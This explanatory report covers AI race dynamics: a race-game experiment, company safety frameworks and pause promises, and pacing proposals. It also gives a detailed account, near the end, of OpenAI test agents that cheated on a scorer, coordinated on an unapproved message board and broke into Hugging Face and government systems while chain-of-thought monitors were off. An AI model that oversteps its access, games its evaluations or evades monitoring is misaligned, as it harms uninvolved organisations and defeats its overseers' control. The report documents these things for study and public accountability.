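With the 10 percent cap, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. With the higher caps, a player does best by matching the rival, and two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones. But a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe should still choose it too, even when winning would carry a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

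### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often with the 90 percent cap than with the 60 percent cap. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions. The study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it was reasonable to expect a large response because the higher cap cut the expected earnings from always choosing Unsafe by three quarters.

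The second prediction was that people who like risk would choose Unsafe at a different rate from people who avoid it. Before the race, each player picked one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 ECUs to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.015, practically zero, from the same data.

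The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers ran the three versions on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the analysed players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. Nationality did not significantly predict Unsafe choices, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

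### Copying the opponent

After the results supported neither prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. These analyses were exploratory, so confirming the patterns requires a new experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient for an opponent's Unsafe move is 0.607 for a player who chose Safe in the previous round and is about level in the race. Such a player's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) are about 1.8 times (e^0.607) as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. If the player would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time after a Safe move, they would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

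The association is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. The coefficient is 0.28, equivalent to an increase of about a third in the odds, and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have played Unsafe more often throughout, which would make their members look as if they were copying each other. The two regressions also give different results for the effect of a player's own last move. In the preregistered type, choosing Unsafe roughly halves the odds that the player chooses it again, while the other regression shows no clear effect.

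Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later, though this is only marginally significant in the most detailed regression. Even that regression explains little of the variation in what people did.

### Falling behind

The paper's title is based on the finding that players take more risks when they are behind, but the evidence for this is mixed. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowers a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (p = 0.048). A full step is a fairly large lead, since a player who chooses Unsafe while the other chooses Safe gains only half a step. The estimate is significant only when the regression controls for the player's first move. Without that control, the reduction is about 21 percent and could easily be chance (p = 0.113).

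The direction of a lead's effect also depends on the player's last move. For someone who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients add up to slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again with each step of lead. So the data do not support a general rule that leaders become careful.

It is hard to tell how being ahead affects players' choices, because choosing Unsafe also puts them ahead. Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. A player who often chooses Unsafe will often be in the lead, which can hide any tendency to relax once ahead. Taking the first move into account removes some of this problem, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be ahead or behind, so they cannot conclude that position caused the choices.

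### Four strategies

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players imitate strategies that earn more. It contains four:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's previous move.

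A player in the model compares their earnings with another player's and switches to the other strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other strategy earns and β is how strongly earnings influence the decision. Players also occasionally switch at random.

When earnings matter a lot (β = 2), the most common strategy is Always Unsafe with the 10 percent cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe with the 60 percent cap and Conditionally Safe with the 90 percent cap. The model then predicts that players choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time, but the real players averaged 64, 56 and 56 percent.

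The model fits the real players' behavior best when β is 0.01. At that value, a player who sees another strategy earning 10 ECUs more adopts it with a probability of 52.5 percent, so the choice is nearly random. Players picking among the four strategies at random would also choose Unsafe about half the time, so the good fit is weak evidence that people used these strategies.

The model is more useful for working out which strategies can survive. Always Safe never can, because an opponent who chooses Unsafe once and then copies every Safe move finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round game with the 90 percent cap, that opponent's risk of a setback is only 10 percent. Unilateral restraint regardless of what the rival does is therefore easy to exploit in this game.

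With the 90 percent cap, Conditionally Safe does well because it avoids the risk of a setback when it loses to a player who always chooses Unsafe. It falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, but it still earns 2 ECUs in every later round. It ends up with 16.6 ECUs on average, while the winner expects only 11.8.

### A private risk and a constant rival

Losing is a safe option in the experiment only because the setback does not affect the loser. A catastrophic AI failure could harm the rival and everyone else, but in the experiment nobody outside the game could lose anything, so there is no externality. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would take more care to protect others, or less because others would suffer the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies in their model could sustain restraint more easily if they took any of society's losses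 into account.

The researchers changed the cap but kept the rivalry the same in every version of the experiment, so they also could not measure how much Unsafe play the rivalry caused. Unsafe paid more in every round, and some people might have chosen it just as often without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, such as transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safe development. The copying pattern makes these policies worth testing, but the experiment did not test any of them.

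The players were individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes. AI companies have far more at stake, answer to regulators and investors, and can negotiate with each other. They also rarely start from equal positions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on nearly four years of running Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which people play the United States, China and AI developers. The game's facilitators emphasise that the power to steer AI is very unequally distributed, partly because the latest models need so much compute. The exercise includes more of the politics of a real race, but its evidence is the facilitators' own insights from running it, not a controlled test of what makes players race.

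### Risk-taking in other contests

Experiments outside AI give some support to the idea that being behind changes behaviour. Medical Xpress (2023) published an account by one of 45 research teams that each designed a test of whether competition makes people less moral. In this team's experiment, people who lost a number-guessing contest became about a third of a standard deviation more dishonest in a later task, while winners did not change. This result was also exploratory, and the team had not yet replicated it.

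A study of tennis players, *The impact of framing effects, competitive state, and time pressure*, found a much larger effect, but only among experts. When the choice was worded positively, experts took the risky option 7 percent of the time when leading and 72 percent when trailing. With negative wording, they took it 13 percent of the time when leading and 81 percent when trailing. Novices responded mainly to the wording. When trailing, they took the risk 7 percent of the time with positive wording and 84 percent with negative wording. Most people in the AI race experiment were presumably novices at that game, so experienced competitors might respond more strongly to their position. However, a tennis player who takes a risk to catch up endangers nobody else.

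### AI models play the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both of the original researchers, also had AI models play the race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded far more sharply to the penalty than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time with the low cap and almost never with the high cap.

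The models responded to rivals in different ways. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, position in the race was a much better predictor than the opponent's last move. An instruction in the prompt about how much risk to accept could shift a model's rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so these results are weak evidence of what a model would do under different instructions.

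Some models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested this on one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players increased from three to four to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. The payoff for each choice also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of the theories in which more companies make a race more dangerous.

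*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) used a different game that also included regulators and users, with AI models playing all the roles. Some users trusted AI systems only if regulators were effective, which should have given regulators a reason to do their job. Instead, developers and regulators tended to behave worse than when users trusted the systems fully.

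## Company promises to hold back dangerous models

The players in the race experiment had no safety standard to follow. Several AI companies have written their own safety standards, and some have promised to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It had revised the policy eight times by July 2026, and the February 2026 revision made the promise depend on what competitors do.

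### How a safety framework works

The if-then rules in a safety framework usually require a set of safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

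The safeguards for that threshold include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around them. It also guards the model's weights (its trained parameters), because a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers. The company first applied these safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), in May 2025.

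Other thresholds cover help with new weapons as harmful as COVID-19, and AI systems with so much access that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The most important threshold for the promise to delay is automated research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. For example, if the effective scale of training normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

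The tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. By early 2026, Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a similar problem with automated research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like.

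The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, are mainly responsible for those judgements. Every three to six months they approve a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and whether the benefits justify them. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway.

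Anthropic must commission an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They can publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

### What happened to the promise to delay

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next safety level before adequate safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. That commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, and the company kept it when rewriting the policy in October 2024.

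The February 2026 revision replaced it with commitments that depend on the competition. Those that can require a delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold:

| Anthropic's competitive position | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
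| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's list, but it follows from the others. It describes the situation in which competitive pressure is greatest and the public most needs a company to keep its promise. Uncertainty also makes delay less likely, because the commitments take effect only when the evidence about competitors is clear or strong, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell.

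Anthropic plans to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for a model that can help make biological weapons but cannot automate research, regardless of what its rivals do. This protects the public, but it does not commit Anthropic to stop if the safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any situation, and it says in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

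### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) attributed the February revision to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

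The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it weakened the promise. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

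Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, had advocated the change. He considered specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blamed the industry. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

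The critics are right that this was a real change, because the old promise contained no exception for careless rivals. It is less clear whether keeping that promise would have made the public safer. In Gan's calculation, one company's restraint lowers the total risk, but by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic claims that pausing alone could raise the risk. That depends on how much a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals' models safer, which Gan leaves out. Anthropic has some evidence of this influence but has not measured it.

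Anthropic added new duties in return. If it goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because its rivals would go ahead anyway, it has to publish a comparison with those rivals and explain how this affected its decision. It also has to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Outsiders would learn more about the danger but still be exposed to it.

### Rival clauses and smaller changes

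Ten months earlier, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay can lapse as soon as a rival gets close. In both cases, one careless company can lead more careful ones to do less, so the public may face weaker safeguards from several companies at once.

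Anthropic had also loosened parts of its policy before 2026. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, it stopped requiring the security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that biological attacks would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a way around the classifiers was more likely to give them that access than theft by an employee.

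Other leading AI companies also quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to a third-party review described in Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

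Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described how the pressure works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and he has a stake in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company speeds up the whole field by leading it.

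A company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model, which may be why companies copied the documents so readily and then weakened the parts that could have stopped them. By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted limits that would also bind their competitors. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

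### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In 2023 he had thought calls for a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

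He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators access like that of employees, then agree on common standards and limits within democratic countries, and finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same. This was the kind of race to the top Amodei describes, though it concerned inspection, which slows a company much less than a limit on its research.

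Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the second step. He thought a few powerful companies from one country should not write the rules for everyone, especially with an exemption from competition law.

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei was prepared to extend it, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

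*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other projects. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable.

### Why six weeks may cost only two or three days

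Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates this postponement slightly.

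The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, then use those improvements when the run begins. They mainly lose the extra help that the new model would have given them in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one (an invented figure). A six-week delay would then set research back by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

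The 14-day wait is shorter, but it would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies again to each new model. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain, for waits that last throughout the takeoff period:

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
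|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period for new AI models would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. It estimates that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay and a 60-day wait a 126-day delay. Research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

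Amodei's September essay argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures comes close to that. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in September he likened Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

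The AI Futures Project favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

A delay of two or three days is still a poor measure of what Anthropic might gain. The purpose was to protect the weights and improve alignment before training, and a larger safety team could do both in six weeks even if the technology as a whole barely slows. But the estimate shows that outsiders should not count on six more weeks to prepare hospitals, power grids or laws.

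OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on pretraining that would apply to every developer at once. Companies would agree not to train models whose perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls below a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They could still make progress outside pretraining, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that they could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider the proposal good but weaker than other ways of slowing down.

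### Whether companies do what they promise

Anthropic's record under its own policy is mixed but fairly well documented. The company says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. It also says it applied the stricter safeguards when tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The company also published some of its failures. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to confirm the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it began tracking the missing techniques. But it resolved two of the problems partly by changing the rules. The new policy allowed six months between tests instead of three and dropped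 the fixed safety margin. Both changes had reasonable arguments behind them, since frequent deadlines had encouraged rushed tests and nobody could measure the margin reliably.

In late 2026, Anthropic acted in some ways more strictly than it had promised in writing. The July version of its policy did not clearly require the pretraining delay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused frontier training in August, after a model escaped its test environment. These decisions reduce exposure while they last, but rivals and the public cannot plan around them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

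A pause is also hard to verify from outside the company. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

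Embedded evaluators could answer that question, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November. It also plans to commission an outside check about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its models are safe. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish the terms, independent auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Evaluators who depend on the company for access can report a broken promise but have no power to enforce it.

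## OpenAI's model tests and the attack on Hugging Face

The first emergency under OpenAI's safety framework came in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, the company's AI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to do this, and did not realise that its models were responsible until about a week later.

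### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous models into two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI promised that if a model reached that level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). The promise was voluntary, and the framework's clause about rivals gave the company some room to relax it.

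OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, its newest public model that July, as High. That rating required protections against the model deceiving its developers or acting unpredictably during heavy use in their research. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of skipping those protections for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the protections were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. That defence would not apply to the models in the July incident, which worked independently for days.

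### From the first signs to disclosure

The tests measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI tested them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. It also did not run chain-of-thought monitors, AI systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, although it already used them on many training runs and most internal coding work.

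The need to measure a model's full ability explains why the tests lacked filters but not why they lacked monitors, because a monitor that only raises an alarm does not lower the model's score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI also published a technical report with a dated account of what staff saw and did:

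| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using an unapproved message board | Continued training and testing |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were probing internal systems | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
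| July 7 | New restrictions were in place | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests and investigated |
| July 20–21 | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

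Staff who responded to the June 27 alert had noticed that the agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the software flaw and let the tests resume two days later, still without chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

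The July 19 alert did not mention Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection the next day, when its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI traces the models' behaviour partly to their training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Some models had received rewards after cheating or tampering with the systems around them. They had also learned to keep trying when a task looked impossible. The hacking test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another, though a few refused to take part.

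METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a model had found its answer, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

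OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. Their findings are good independent evidence about what the models did, but they do not cover the company's choices in May and June.

OpenAI blames the models' behaviour, the missing safeguards and its own failure to pass warnings to the right people. It does not list release deadlines or competition among the causes.

### Evidence that competition mattered

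The best evidence of pressure to hurry is a set of emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times viewed the emails and reported that executives told the two employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time (republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no extra security measures followed, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, by the AI critic Marcus (2026).

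The emails raised the same problem that OpenAI later admitted, a lack of monitoring during tests. A release deadline cannot fully explain the attack, because a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Pressure to release products may still have left the whole testing system poorly monitored, prototypes included. The emails predate both the June 27 decision to let a test continue and the July 7 restart, so they cannot show why staff made those choices.

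A company can also hurry for reasons other than competition, and the people who cited competition at OpenAI spoke anonymously. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). These employees worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain OpenAI's secrets, which is a different danger from a poorly monitored test. WIRED's *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI* (August 2026) also quoted staff on the pressure to ship products.

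OpenAI had a motive to hurry. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power used by its new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that needed to run the models being monitored. A company in a race had good reason to avoid using that much computing power, but it is an inference that OpenAI left the monitors off to save time or money.

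OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times article, includes his reply.

Release schedules probably influenced how OpenAI responded to a warning about monitoring. There is weaker evidence that fear of particular rivals set those schedules, and the evidence does not show that competition caused the attack.

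### Who was exposed

Hugging Face was not involved in the tests and had no chance to refuse them. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The company defended itself with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026).

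The agents also entered a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another service that OpenAI has not named. They could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials from its own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products.

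In September, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also reached government systems:

- **Australia:** In June, before the Hugging Face attack, agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. They did not access individual medical records. The government learned of the breach almost three months later, and OpenAI apologised for its response, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.
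- **United States:** Agents targeted websites of the Commerce Department, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, reported.
- **United Nations:** Agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub more than 16,000 times in three months, according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*. Scanning a system means probing it, which does not necessarily involve breaking in.

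The US incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents. He also announced a broad review of how the company's agents had used the internet during training and testing, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

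These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but they exposed organisations that had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research. Late disclosure made this worse, because a government cannot repair a breach until it knows about it.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. Someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Google made a similar disclosure, according to 杨's summary, but OpenAI had reported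 the most incidents, more than ten in all.

OpenAI's management therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The companies face the same competition, train models in similar ways and give them similar tests, so the pattern alone does not show which of these matters most. OpenAI's larger number of incidents could reflect worse safeguards, more testing or a more thorough search of its records.

### The pause and the "Critical" rating

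Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, several safety experts told Nolan that the models in the attack already seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but thought this could be disputed because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model to receive that rating, so OpenAI never gave it to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

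OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28, while smaller-scale training continued. These measures delayed development, but whether they amounted to the promised halt is debatable. The framework allowed development to resume once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decided what was adequate. OpenAI was also planning to rewrite the framework at the time.

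OpenAI paused unilaterally. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to slow down despite the pressure to move fast to win customers.

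### New safeguards

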